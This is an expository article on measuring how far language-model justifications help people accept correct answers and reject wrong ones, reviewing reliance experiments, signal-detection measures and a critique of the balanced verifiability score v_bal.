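# Error verifiability: measuring whether a language model's justifications help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones

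## What it means for a justification to reveal errors

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually gives reasons for its answers, such as worked steps for a sum or supporting facts for a question about history or health. Many readers have little else to go on when they decide whether to believe an answer. Error verifiability is the degree to which those reasons lead readers to accept correct answers and reject incorrect ones. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines the term and a score for it, though experimenters had been measuring much the same thing under other names since at least 2021.

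The lungs contain a higher percentage of water than the skin. For an experiment on how far people rely on language models, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT write a paragraph in support of the wrong answer, skin. The result was fluent. It described skin as the body's largest organ and about 64% water, which keeps it elastic. It gave the figure for the lungs as about 83%, but called this "relative to their tissue composition" and ranked skin higher because there is so much of it. A reader who knows no anatomy can still reject this answer, because the question was about percentages and 83 is more than 64.

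Another wrong answer from the same experiment was that gorillas have twice as many hairs per square inch as humans. The supporting paragraph gave figures of 1,000 to 2,000 hairs per square inch for humans and 3,000 to 4,000 for gorillas. These figures fit the answer but are false, since the two species have similar hair density. Nothing in the paragraph reveals the error, so a reader would have to look the numbers up to find it.

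People can accept a wrong answer even when its justification visibly contradicts itself. Three of the twelve wrong-answer paragraphs did so, as the skin paragraph does, and participants still accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the paragraph was consistent. The comparison is rough because the contradictions were confined to three particular questions, but it is a reason to measure how readers respond to a text as well as what it contains.

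### The two-by-two table

In Zhu and colleagues' set-up, a model receives a question and returns an *answer* and a *justification*, which is any reasoning chain, explanation or argument shown to the reader. Reasoning that stays hidden from the user does not count, since it cannot help or mislead someone who never reads it. The *rater*, who is either a person or a second language model, gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether the answer is correct.

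Raters work under two viewing conditions. In the answer-only condition they see the question and the bare answer. In the answer-plus-justification condition they see the justification too. It is tempting to skip the answer-only condition and just count how often raters are right with the justification in front of them, but that count cannot tell a helpful justification from an easy question or a knowledgeable rater. (The score that Zhu and colleagues propose, v_bal, also uses the answer-only verdicts to sort the answers into groups.)

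Under either condition, each verdict falls into one of four boxes.

| | Rater accepts | Rater rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is correct** | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| **Answer is wrong** | False acceptance | Correct rejection |

Two rates, one for each row, describe the whole table:

- H, the correct acceptance rate = correct answers accepted ÷ all correct answers
- F, the false acceptance rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers

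The letters come from older research on perception, where a yes to a real signal is a hit and a yes to nothing is a false alarm. Some papers on finding mistakes in reasoning use "false alarm" for reporting an error where there is none, which in the table above is a false rejection. H and F combine into two simple summaries:

- Discrimination = H − F
- Balanced accuracy = (H + (1 − F)) ÷ 2

Balanced accuracy is the average of two percentages, the share of correct answers judged correctly and the share of wrong answers judged correctly. It is equivalent to H − F on a different scale, where 50% corresponds to an H − F of zero.

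Zhu and colleagues use an example to show why raw accuracy is inadequate. A model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a rater accepts every answer without reading the justifications. The rater's raw accuracy is 90%. But the rater has accepted all 90 correct answers and all 10 incorrect ones, so H and F are both 100%. Discrimination is therefore zero, and balanced accuracy is (100% + 0%) ÷ 2, or 50%, which is chance level. *Deceptively simple*, a paper on lie detection, notes that a person who tends to believe everyone will likewise look like a good judge of lies if most of the test statements are true.

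### Separating judgment from willingness to say yes

Acceptance bias is a rater's tendency to accept answers, or to reject them, whether or not they are correct. Subtracting F from H removes the crudest effect of this bias but not all of it. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists the subtraction among the measures that still mix bias with the ability to tell cases apart.

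The alternative they explain comes from signal detection theory. The theory supposes that each answer strikes the rater as more or less right. Correct answers strike the rater as more right on average, with plenty of overlap, and the rater accepts whenever the impression passes some threshold. The quantity d′ (pronounced "d prime") is the distance between the average impression from correct answers and the average impression from wrong ones, in standard deviations. The quantity c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative c means a lenient rater and a positive c a strict one. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the formulas, which need only H and F:

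- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −(z(H) + z(F)) ÷ 2

The function z takes a percentage and gives the point on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, that has that percentage of the area under the curve to its left. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A rater who accepts 84% of correct answers and 16% of wrong ones has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0.

Suppose this rater becomes more lenient but no better or worse at telling answers apart. In Stanislaw and Todorov's illustration, the threshold is half a standard deviation below the midpoint, which makes H 93% and F 31%, so H − F falls from 68 points to 62. With the threshold two standard deviations below the midpoint, H is 99.9% and F is 84%, so H − F is only 16 points. d′ stays at 2 throughout. A similar problem arose in radiology. In 1949 Garland, the president of the radiologists' North American society, noted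 that different radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, and it took some time to discover that different response biases were part of the reason.

Balanced accuracy can hide which kind of error a rater tends to make, as Dong and colleagues show with language models as the raters. On When2Call, a test of whether a model calls an outside tool when it should, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini have balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely calls the tool, even where it should, while Phi calls it on most examples, including many where it should not. The two models therefore need opposite corrections.

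The signal-detection measure d′ is independent of bias only if the impressions from correct and from wrong answers both follow a bell curve with the same spread, which cannot be checked from yes-or-no verdicts. It is also undefined for a rater who accepts every answer, because z(100%) is infinite. A common fix is to add half an observation to each box of the table. In the example of 90 correct and 10 wrong answers, however, this gives a d′ of about 0.85 to a rater who accepts everything without reading it, only because the two rows have different totals. When there are few wrong answers, comparing H and F directly is safer.

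### Persuading and informing

A justification can raise the correct acceptance rate in two different ways. Suppose raters judge 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, first without justifications and then with one of two justifications attached to each. The figures in this table are invented, and the last column applies the same rates to a model that is right 90% of the time.

| | H | F | H − F | Balanced accuracy | d′ | c | Raw accuracy, model 90% right |
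|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 50% | 30% | 20 points | 60% | 0.52 | +0.26 | 52% |
| With a persuasive justification | 70% | 50% | 20 points | 60% | 0.52 | −0.26 | 68% |
| With an informative justification | 70% | 20% | 50 points | 75% | 1.37 | +0.16 | 71% |

With either justification, raters accept 70 of the 100 correct answers instead of 50. With the persuasive one, they also accept 20 more wrong answers, so discrimination, balanced accuracy and d′ do not change. Only c shifts, from strict to lenient, which means that raters accept answers more readily whether or not they are correct.

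The informative justification lowers F while raising H. Leniency alone cannot do this, because a lower threshold lets in more correct answers and more wrong ones. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that H can rise while F falls only if the overlap between correct and wrong answers shrinks. For that to happen, the justification has to look different when the answer is wrong, in a way the rater notices.

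The last column shows that when the model is mostly right, persuasion alone raises raw accuracy by 16 points, and genuine information adds only 3 more. Someone who measured only raw accuracy would wrongly conclude that the persuasive justification provided nearly all the possible benefit.

Kim and colleagues' experiment gave a result somewhere between these cases. In it, 308 people answered hard two-choice factual questions with help from a fictional model that was wrong half the time. Agreement with the model's correct answers gives H, and agreement with its wrong answers gives F.

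| What participants saw with the answer | H | F | H − F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Links to sources, no explanation | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |

The values are negative because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, so the model's wrong answers seemed more plausible than its correct ones. Explanations raised both rates, H by 11.0 points and F by 4.6. At face value, they made people more willing to agree and also helped them slightly to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. But the difference between 11.0 and 4.6 may be chance. Kim and colleagues report the interactions that reached statistical significance, and for agreement they report none between the presence of an explanation and the correctness of the answer.

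Links to sources did better than explanations. With links, H rose by 6.2 points and F fell by 10.0, and the difference between the effects on correct and on wrong answers was significant. This is a real example of informing people, which the explanations did not do, although a link is not quite a justification because the evidence is on another page.

### Faithfulness, simulatability and calibration

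Researchers also hold explanations to other standards, and a justification can meet those and still leave its errors hidden.

*Simulatability* is how much an explanation helps people predict what the model will do. Someone who has read the gorilla paragraph can predict that the model will also call gorillas hairier than humans per square inch, but this doesn't help them decide whether gorillas are hairier.

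*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model that gives 90% confidence for every answer and gets 90 out of 100 questions right is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help a reader identify the ten wrong answers.

A justification is *faithful* if it reports how the model actually reached its answer. Kim and colleagues set faithfulness aside. They define an explanation as reasons why the answer is correct, which need not be the reasons why the model produced it. An unfaithful justification can still be easy to check. When the researchers asked ChatGPT for the skin paragraph, they told it which answer to defend, so the paragraph can hardly be a record of how a model arrived at "skin". A reader can still compare the 64% with the 83%. A faithful justification could also rest on figures the reader cannot check, like the gorilla's.

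Readers also may not be able to tell which explanations are faithful. In an experiment reported in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They rated reasoning traces, the text the model produced while working on the question, as helpful in 56.5% of responses, the lowest share for any type of explanation. They gave the highest ratings to after-the-fact explanations that the researchers had generated independently of that reasoning.

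## Early experiments with explained answers, 2021 to 2024

By 2021 several studies had reported that people make better decisions when an AI system explains its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in these studies was considerably more accurate than the people using it. In one study, people distinguishing genuine hotel reviews from fake ones were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Because the AI was so much more accurate than its users, explanations that only persuaded people to follow it would still have raised their accuracy.

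Bansal and colleagues picked questions on which people and the AI did about equally well. Each participant classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. The 1,626 participants, about 100 in each condition, earned money for correct decisions. Those judging reviews earned a further bonus if their accuracy exceeded 90%, which they could not reach by copying the AI.

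One group worked without the AI. Every other group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and most of these groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was a set of highlighted words that supported the AI's verdict. For the LSAT, it was an argument of a sentence or two, the closest thing in the study to what a chatbot writes. The researchers prepared these arguments by hand, with help from a test-preparation book, because they found no automatic method that produced reasonable ones.

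On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. With the AI's recommendation and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, better than either they or the AI did alone. Adding highlights explaining the AI's verdict left them at 88%. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks either.

This result combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's choice made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as a merely persuasive justification would. The book reviews were an exception, which the paper's abstract leaves out: explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could easily see most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so they may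 have come to distrust the AI. In a sample of their comments, 30% said they mostly ignored it, compared with 11% on the LSAT.

There is little evidence either way about wrong answers. An AI that is right on 84% of 50 reviews makes eight mistakes, and one that is right on 65% of 20 LSAT questions makes seven. Many people judged each mistake, but they all judged the same few, so one or two unusual reviews could have shifted the result.

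The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for both verdicts whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed less often with its low-confidence recommendations, but their final decisions were no more accurate. On the LSAT, doubting the AI is not enough to get the right answer, because someone who rejects its choice must still pick from three others.

### Evidence from Wikipedia

Explanations did better in a 2021 experiment on factual questions, which González, Bansal and colleagues reported in *Do Explanations Help Users Detect Errors in Open-Domain QA?* Their system searched Wikipedia for short answers to questions that people had asked Google. The researchers recruited 525 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and asked each to accept or reject 40 answers, half of them wrong. Participants gained 15 cents in bonus pay for accepting a correct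 answer, lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for rejecting an answer.

González and colleagues measured users' ability to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, which they called "error-detectability". Zhu and colleagues later used "error verifiability" for a similar idea, but applied it to the justification rather than the reader.

Some participants heard the answers from a synthetic voice and others read them on a screen. Each of the seven groups had 75 people. Because half the answers were wrong, raw accuracy is effectively the same as balanced accuracy, and the last column is derived from it.

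| What came with the answer | Accuracy | H − F |
|---|---|---|
| Heard: nothing | 57.2% | 14 points |
| Heard: confidence | 68.1% | 36 points |
| Heard: confidence and one sentence from Wikipedia | 75.6% | 51 points |
| Heard: confidence and a paragraph from Wikipedia | 70.4% | 41 points |
| Heard: confidence and a one-sentence summary | 71.3% | 43 points |
| Read: confidence and one sentence from Wikipedia | 74.7% | 49 points |
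| Read: confidence and a paragraph from Wikipedia | 77.6% | 55 points |

Paragraphs worked much better when people read them than when they heard them. Listeners who heard a paragraph did not do significantly better than listeners who heard only the confidence. The spoken paragraphs lasted 30 to 40 seconds, and only 30% of listeners thought the length was right, compared with over 85% of readers. Listeners also did worse with the summary than with the single sentence, which was just as short but contained fewer facts. Readers did slightly better with the paragraph than with the sentence, but the difference may be due to chance.

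The spoken sentence persuaded people, but it also helped them tell correct answers from wrong ones. Their acceptance of wrong answers fell from 40% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct answers, inferred from the accuracy figures, rose from about 76% to about 85%. Readers accepted even fewer wrong answers, 32% with a sentence and 30% with a paragraph. But no group read the answer with only its confidence and no explanation, so part of the readers' advantage may come from reading rather than from the explanation.

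The choice of questions also matters. González and colleagues removed cases in which the system gave the right answer with irrelevant evidence. For example, when asked who plays Oscar in *The Office*, it named the right actor but quoted a passage that never mentions the show. Every remaining correct answer had a supporting passage, which made the passages a better guide to correctness than they would be in ordinary use. But the researchers also removed answers of the wrong type, such as a place in reply to a question about a date, which would have been easy to catch as errors.

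The same 30% of the questions often misled people. In most of these cases, the passage made the answer sound plausible without confirming it. For example, the system named Saint Anthony of Padua as the patron saint of adoptive parents, but the passage described him only as a Portuguese friar. In other cases, the passage shared words with the question. The system answered that baseball's National League has 30 teams, but the sentence it quoted gives 30 as the total for two leagues, with 15 in each.

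### Explanations written by ChatGPT

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested explanations written by a language model, which, unlike quoted passages, can misstate what Wikipedia says. Eighty crowdworkers, 16 in each of five conditions, each judged 20 claims, half of them true. The claims came from a game in which players write statements based on Wikipedia to fool one another. For each claim, ChatGPT received ten paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia and wrote a short verdict with reasons. Its verdicts were right 78% of the time. One group saw these explanations, and another saw the ten paragraphs instead, as a stand-in for search results.

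People with no help judged 59% of the claims correctly. ChatGPT's explanations raised this to 74% and the paragraphs to 73%, but people took 1.01 minutes per claim with the explanations and 2.53 with the paragraphs. These overall figures favor ChatGPT, but the comparison changes when the claims it got right are separated from those it got wrong.

| What participants saw with the claim | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong | Average of the two |
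|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 61% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 66.5% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | 64.5% |
| Explanation and paragraphs | 87% | 43% | 65% |

When the explanation was wrong, people accepted ChatGPT's wrong verdict 65% of the time and did worse than people who had no help. The average in the last column, which is balanced accuracy with respect to ChatGPT's verdicts, was higher with the paragraphs than with the explanation. That difference is uncertain because each group had only 16 people and each person saw only four or five wrong explanations on average.

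In this experiment, people relied too much on ChatGPT's verdicts when they came with reasons. The results cannot show whether the reasons caused this or whether being told "true" or "false" would have been enough, because the comparison group saw only the claim and nobody saw a verdict without reasons.

People who resisted a wrong explanation most often did so because they noticed that it contradicted itself (40.7% of such cases). One true claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called it false, then explained that he died in Massachusetts and was buried in the Bronx, New York. "The explanation sounds like it's actually agreeing with the claim," one participant wrote. When people also had the paragraphs, they mostly relied on those to overrule ChatGPT, but they took 2.7 minutes per claim and were not significantly more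 accurate than with the paragraphs alone.

Si and colleagues also had ChatGPT argue for and against each claim, and showed people both arguments. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on claims where the ordinary explanation was wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% on claims where it was right. People no longer had a verdict to copy and had to decide which argument was stronger, and ChatGPT could argue convincingly for the wrong side by inventing facts. For example, one claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in career wins. The supporting argument repeated this and the opposing one correctly ranked him fifth, but readers could not tell from the texts which rank was correct. Researchers tested two-sided explanations again in 2026, on exam problems that participants could not solve themselves.

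### When people can check, and when they bother

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. This would explain why explanations help in some experiments and not in others. Fok and Weld had both worked on the study of reviews and LSAT questions.

The paper's main example is a maze. If an AI says only that there is a way through, the person must either trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the route, the person can check whether the route crosses a wall. Many problems in computer science are similarly slow to solve but quick to check once someone supplies a solution. However, a failed check may not show that the AI's answer is wrong. If the route crosses a wall, there may still be another way through.

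The same idea explains the difference between the Wikipedia questions and the reviews. Readers can confirm that Einstein was born in Ulm from one sentence in a trusted source. But they can't tell whether a review is positive from a highlighted phrase praising the film's special effects, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. They count five in which the explanation enabled verification, including those of González and colleagues, and in all five the person and AI together outperformed either alone. They found no clear benefit from explanations in the other 24. In three of these, the person and AI together did outperform either alone, but they also did so when the person saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence.

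This clean split warrants some caution because Fok and Weld decided which explanations enabled verification when the results were already known, and they offer no independent test for it. They debatably put the LSAT arguments among the explanations that do not enable verification, though a careful reader can in principle check whether a short logical argument holds. If readers fail to do so, it may be because checking is too much work.

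Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested the role of effort directly in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They suggest that people weigh the work of checking an answer against the ease of accepting it. In five experiments with 731 people in total, participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. The researchers measured overreliance, which is the same quantity as F.

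Drawing the AI's route on the maze reduced overreliance in large mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. The route was just as checkable in a small maze, but a person could solve that maze almost as easily. An explanation therefore has to make checking an answer both possible and easier than doing the task. People's overall accuracy also rose in the large mazes, which suggests that they had not simply become more suspicious. Indiscriminately rejecting answers from an AI that is right 80% of the time would have made them less accurate.

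The form of the explanation also mattered. When the researchers gave the same route as written directions ("left, up, right"), people relied on wrong answers as much as they did with no explanation. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned 50 cents instead of one cent, so how well an explanation reveals errors depends partly on what the reader gains by finding them.

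These mazes are an unusually favourable case because whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, which anyone who followed the line could see. A false figure in a fluent paragraph is harder to spot. ChatGPT's explanations in the fact-checking experiment were quick to read, but checking their facts would have required going back to the sources.

### No common measure

These experiments all asked whether explanations help people use an AI's answers well, but their numbers are hard to compare.

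| Experiment | Share of AI answers that were wrong | Comparison without an explanation | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | 16% on reviews, 35% on the LSAT | AI's answer with its confidence | Accuracy of the final decision |
| González and colleagues | 50% | AI's answer, with or without its confidence | Accuracy, H and F |
| Si and colleagues | 22% | Claim without an AI verdict | Accuracy and time |
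| Vasconcelos and colleagues | 20% in most experiments | AI's answer alone | F |

The share of wrong answers can change which kind of help appears better, even when the help itself stays the same. Suppose people judged claims as they did in the ChatGPT experiment. If ChatGPT's verdict were wrong half the time, their accuracy would be 61% with its explanations and 66.5% with the Wikipedia paragraphs. If it were wrong only 16% of the time, their accuracy would be about 79% with the explanations and 75% with the paragraphs.

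Researchers also disagreed about what to measure. Fok and Weld object to judging people by whether they accept correct answers and reject wrong ones. Someone who is right 60% of the time has good reason to trust an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, and it seems unfair to call that trust overreliance in the rare case where the AI is wrong. They prefer to measure the combined accuracy of the person and the AI. Their objection is reasonable when H and F are used to grade people's decisions, but it is weaker when the aim is to grade explanations by how well they reveal which answers are wrong.

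Zhu and colleagues say that earlier work on overreliance, including that of Bansal and of Fok and Weld, offered no formal metric for whether explanations help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. González's experiment came close, since it used equal numbers of correct and wrong answers and reported how often people accepted each kind. But its averages do not show whether an explanation helped people avoid mistakes they would otherwise have made or merely left their correct judgments unchanged. A score that distinguished the two would also have to use the judgments people made when they saw only the answer.

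## The balanced verifiability score and how it is calculated

Zhu and colleagues calculate their score, v_bal, from two verdicts on each answer. A rater judges the answer alone, then judges it again with its justification. v_bal measures how often the second verdict is right, both on answers the rater first judged correctly and on those the rater first got wrong.

Five quantities describe each answer:

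- G is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
- y_0 is the answer-only verdict, 1 for accept and 0 for reject.
- c_0 is 1 if the answer-only verdict is right, meaning that y_0 equals G, and 0 otherwise.
- y_j is the verdict with the justification, again 1 for accept and 0 for reject.
- c_j is 1 if the verdict with the justification is right, and 0 otherwise.

A rater who rejects a wrong answer has reached the right verdict without accepting the answer, so y_0 is 0 and c_0 is 1.

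G comes from an answer key. On multiple-choice questions, a program compares the letter the model chose with the key, and counts the answer as wrong if it cannot find a letter. On math questions, the same answer can be written in many ways, so when a simple comparison finds no match, the language model GPT-5.2 judges whether the two answers are equivalent.

G and c_0 together divide the answers into four groups, or cells.

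| Cell | The answer is | Answer-only verdict | The verdict with the justification is right if the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP (true positive) | Correct | Accept | Still accepts |
| FN (false negative) | Correct | Reject | Now accepts |
| TN (true negative) | Wrong | Reject | Still rejects |
| FP (false positive) | Wrong | Accept | Now rejects |

The names are easy to misread because they describe the rater's baseline verdict, given before seeing the justification. FP contains the wrong answers that the rater first accepted. A high FP score is therefore good. A score of 0.9 means that the rater rejected 90% of these answers when shown the justification.

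Each cell's score is the share of its answers for which c_j is 1. v_bal is the plain average of the four:

v_bal = (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP) ÷ 4

Equivalently, if we choose one of the four cells at random and then an answer at random from that cell, v_bal is the probability that the rater, with the justification, judges that answer correctly. It ranges from 0, where every verdict is wrong, to 1, where every verdict is right.

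### Why the score balances twice

v_bal gives correct and wrong answers equal weight, as balanced accuracy does, so that a rater cannot score well just by agreeing with a model that is usually right. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, analyses the same average in ordinary classification, where it is usually called macro recall, and shows that it doesn't depend on how common each class is in the test set. Likewise, v_bal would stay the same if a test contained three times as many wrong answers and the rater still judged the same share correctly in each cell.

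v_bal extends balanced accuracy by also balancing answers the rater first judged correctly against answers the rater first misjudged. Because c_j alone cannot distinguish a helpful justification from an easy question, Zhu and colleagues want a score that reflects both whether a justification corrects a rater who would otherwise have been wrong and whether it avoids misleading a rater who would have been right.

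Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, had made a similar case for recording a first decision. Participants in their design decide, receive the AI's advice and then decide again. Without a record of the first decision, a researcher cannot tell whether someone who followed correct advice recognized it as correct or had already reached the same conclusion alone.

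They leave out every case where the person's first decision agrees with the advice, because agreement doesn't show whom the person relied on. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also uses the four outcomes that remain. One of them is over-reliance, which means abandoning a correct decision to follow wrong advice. In a task with two possible answers, the remaining cases correspond to the FN and TN cells. v_bal also keeps the other two cells, TP and FP. Keeping them matters most for FP, where the rater has accepted the AI's mistake and has a chance to notice it by reading the justification.

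Another difference is that Schemmer's participants make their first decision before they see any advice, whereas raters in the answer-only condition have already seen the AI's answer. v_bal therefore measures what the justification adds to the answer and excludes the answer's own effect on the reader.

### A worked example

Suppose a model gives 200 answers, 180 correct and 20 wrong, and in the answer-only condition the rater accepts 150 of the correct answers and rejects 8 of the wrong ones.

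| Cell | Answers | Right with the answer only | Right with the justification | Cell score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP | 150 | 150 | 147 | 0.98 |
| FN | 30 | 0 | 24 | 0.80 |
| TN | 8 | 8 | 4 | 0.50 |
| FP | 12 | 0 | 3 | 0.25 |
| All | 200 | 158 | 178 | |

The four cell scores add up to 2.53, so v_bal is 2.53 ÷ 4, or about 0.63.

Raw accuracy rises from 79% to 89%, entirely because the rater now accepts 171 correct answers instead of 150. On the wrong answers, the rater catches 3 errors they had missed when judging the answer alone but misses 4 they had caught, so the number of errors caught falls from 8 to 7.

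Balanced accuracy also rises, from 0.617 to 0.65, because the correct acceptance rate H increases from 83.3% to 95% while the false acceptance rate F increases only from 60% to 65%. Someone who used the justifications to catch mistakes would be slightly worse off, but this shows up only in the separate figures for wrong answers, not in raw accuracy, balanced accuracy or v_bal.

An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why those figures are needed. Adding explanations to an AI's advice raised an overall measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that may be due to chance. The paper warns against reading the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

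In the worked example, v_bal is a little lower than balanced accuracy because the two scores weight the cells differently. Balanced accuracy counts the 150 TP answers five times as much as the 30 FN answers, which gives a success rate of 0.95 on the 180 correct answers. v_bal counts the two cells equally, which gives (0.98 + 0.80) ÷ 2, or 0.89. For the wrong answers, the success rate is 0.35 in balanced accuracy and 0.375 in v_bal. The two scores are equal if the rater's answer-only verdicts are right on exactly half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones, or if the final success rate doesn't depend on the answer-only verdict.

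Because v_bal weights the cells equally, each answer in a small cell counts far more than each answer in a large one. A single verdict moves v_bal by about 3.1 percentage points in the TN cell, which has 8 answers, but by less than 0.2 in the TP cell, which has 150. Suppose someone rewrote the justifications so that the rater caught 2 more errors in the TN cell but also rejected 37 more correct answers in the TP cell. v_bal would still be 0.63, while raw accuracy would fall from 89% to 71.5%. That could be a good trade where a missed error is a disaster and a needless rejection takes only a minute to recheck, but a terrible one in other settings. The equal weights are a choice about what matters, and the formula has no way to adjust them.

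### Strategies that score 0.5

Zhu and colleagues describe 0.5 as the score for verification at a random level, but a rater can also get 0.5 under the formula without guessing. The cases in this table and the argument after it come from analyzing the formula, not from their experiments.

| What the rater does in the answer-plus-justification condition | TP | FN | TN | FP | v_bal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
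| Accepts every answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Rejects every answer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tosses a coin (on average) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Keeps the answer-only verdict | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reverses the answer-only verdict | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Chance is 0.5, even though there are four cells, because the rater chooses only between accepting and rejecting an answer. Opitz shows that random guessing among n classes gives a macro recall of 1 ÷ n, so chance would be 0.25 if the rater had to guess which of the four cells an answer belongs to.

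All five strategies have something in common: the rater uses no information about the answer beyond the first verdict. Suppose that a rater, on seeing the justifications, accepts a share *a* of the answers that he or she first accepted and a share *b* of those first rejected, whether or not they are correct. The cell scores are then:

- TP: a
- FP: 1 − a
- FN: b
- TN: 1 − b

These always add up to 2, so v_bal is 0.5 for any *a* and *b*. Accepting everything sets both *a* and *b* to 1, and keeping the answer-only verdict sets *a* to 1 and *b* to 0.

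To score above 0.5, a rater has to separate correct from wrong answers within a group that all received the same first verdict. The formula can be rearranged to show this directly. If D_accepted is H − F among the answers the rater first accepted, and D_rejected is H − F among those first rejected, then:

v_bal = 0.5 + (D_accepted + D_rejected) ÷ 4

In the worked example, the rater first accepted 150 correct and 12 wrong answers. With the justifications, the rater still accepts 98% of these correct answers and 75% of the wrong ones, a gap of 23 points. Of the answers they first rejected, the rater now accepts 80% of the correct ones and 50% of the wrong ones, a gap of 30 points. The score is 0.5 + (0.23 + 0.30) ÷ 4, or 0.63 as before.

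A rater can therefore make good decisions and still have a v_bal of 0.5. An expert who judges 95% of answers correctly without justifications, and keeps every verdict after reading them, scores the same 0.5 as someone tossing a coin, because in both cases the second verdicts add no information to the first.

### Does v_bal isolate the justification?

Zhu and colleagues write that a v_bal score of 1.0 means that justifications are always associated with correct verdicts. This cautious description is right. The claim in the paper's introduction that v_bal measures verifiability while "isolating the effect of the justification" is too strong, because a rater can score well above 0.5 without reading the justification.

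Suppose a rater ignores the justifications and judges every answer afresh each time. Each verdict is right with probability 0.8, regardless of the answer and of the rater's first verdict. The expected score is then 0.8 in every cell, so v_bal is 0.8. This is higher than in the worked example, where the rater read the justifications.

This rater appears to have corrected 80% of their initial mistakes, which make up the FP and FN cells, and changed 20% of their correct verdicts to incorrect ones, but their overall accuracy was 80% both times. Someone who looked only at the FP cell would credit the justifications with exposing four out of five errors.

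The cause is regression to the mean. When researchers select cases for extreme results on a noisy measure, those cases tend to be less extreme when measured again. The FP and FN cells contain the answers a rater misjudged the first time. If some of those mistakes were bad luck, the rater will do better on a second try even with no new information.

Psychologists have made the same mistake in studies of unconscious learning. In *Regressive research*, Shanks (2016) simulated 200 people, each with a score for task performance and a score for awareness of what they had learned, with a correlation of 0.28 between the two. Average performance was 101 for the whole group and 64 for the people whose awareness score was zero or less. Researchers have often taken this pattern as proof of learning without awareness. Shanks argues that it must appear for purely statistical reasons, because some people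 score low on awareness only through measurement error.

How much this inflates v_bal depends on how closely a rater's second verdict would match the first if there were no justification. A rater who always repeats the first verdict scores 0.5, and the rater with independent verdicts scores 0.8. Suppose a third rater repeats the first verdict on a random half of the answers and judges the other half afresh, again with a 0.8 chance of being right. This rater scores 0.9 in the TP and TN cells and 0.4 in the FP and FN cells, for an average of 0.65, which is still higher than the score in the worked example.

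Language models used as raters vary from one run to the next. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked GPT-4.1-mini, one of the three raters that Zhu and colleagues use, to pick the better response in each of 29 pairs, 50 times per pair. The model disagreed with its own majority verdict 13.9% of the time. The figure was still 7.9% with the temperature set to zero, which is meant to remove randomness and is the setting used in the v_bal experiments. Yagubyan chose responses of similar quality, so verdicts on whether an answer is correct may well be steadier. But *Rating Roulette* (2025) also found wide variation. On one benchmark, the most consistent model tested gave the same judgment on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

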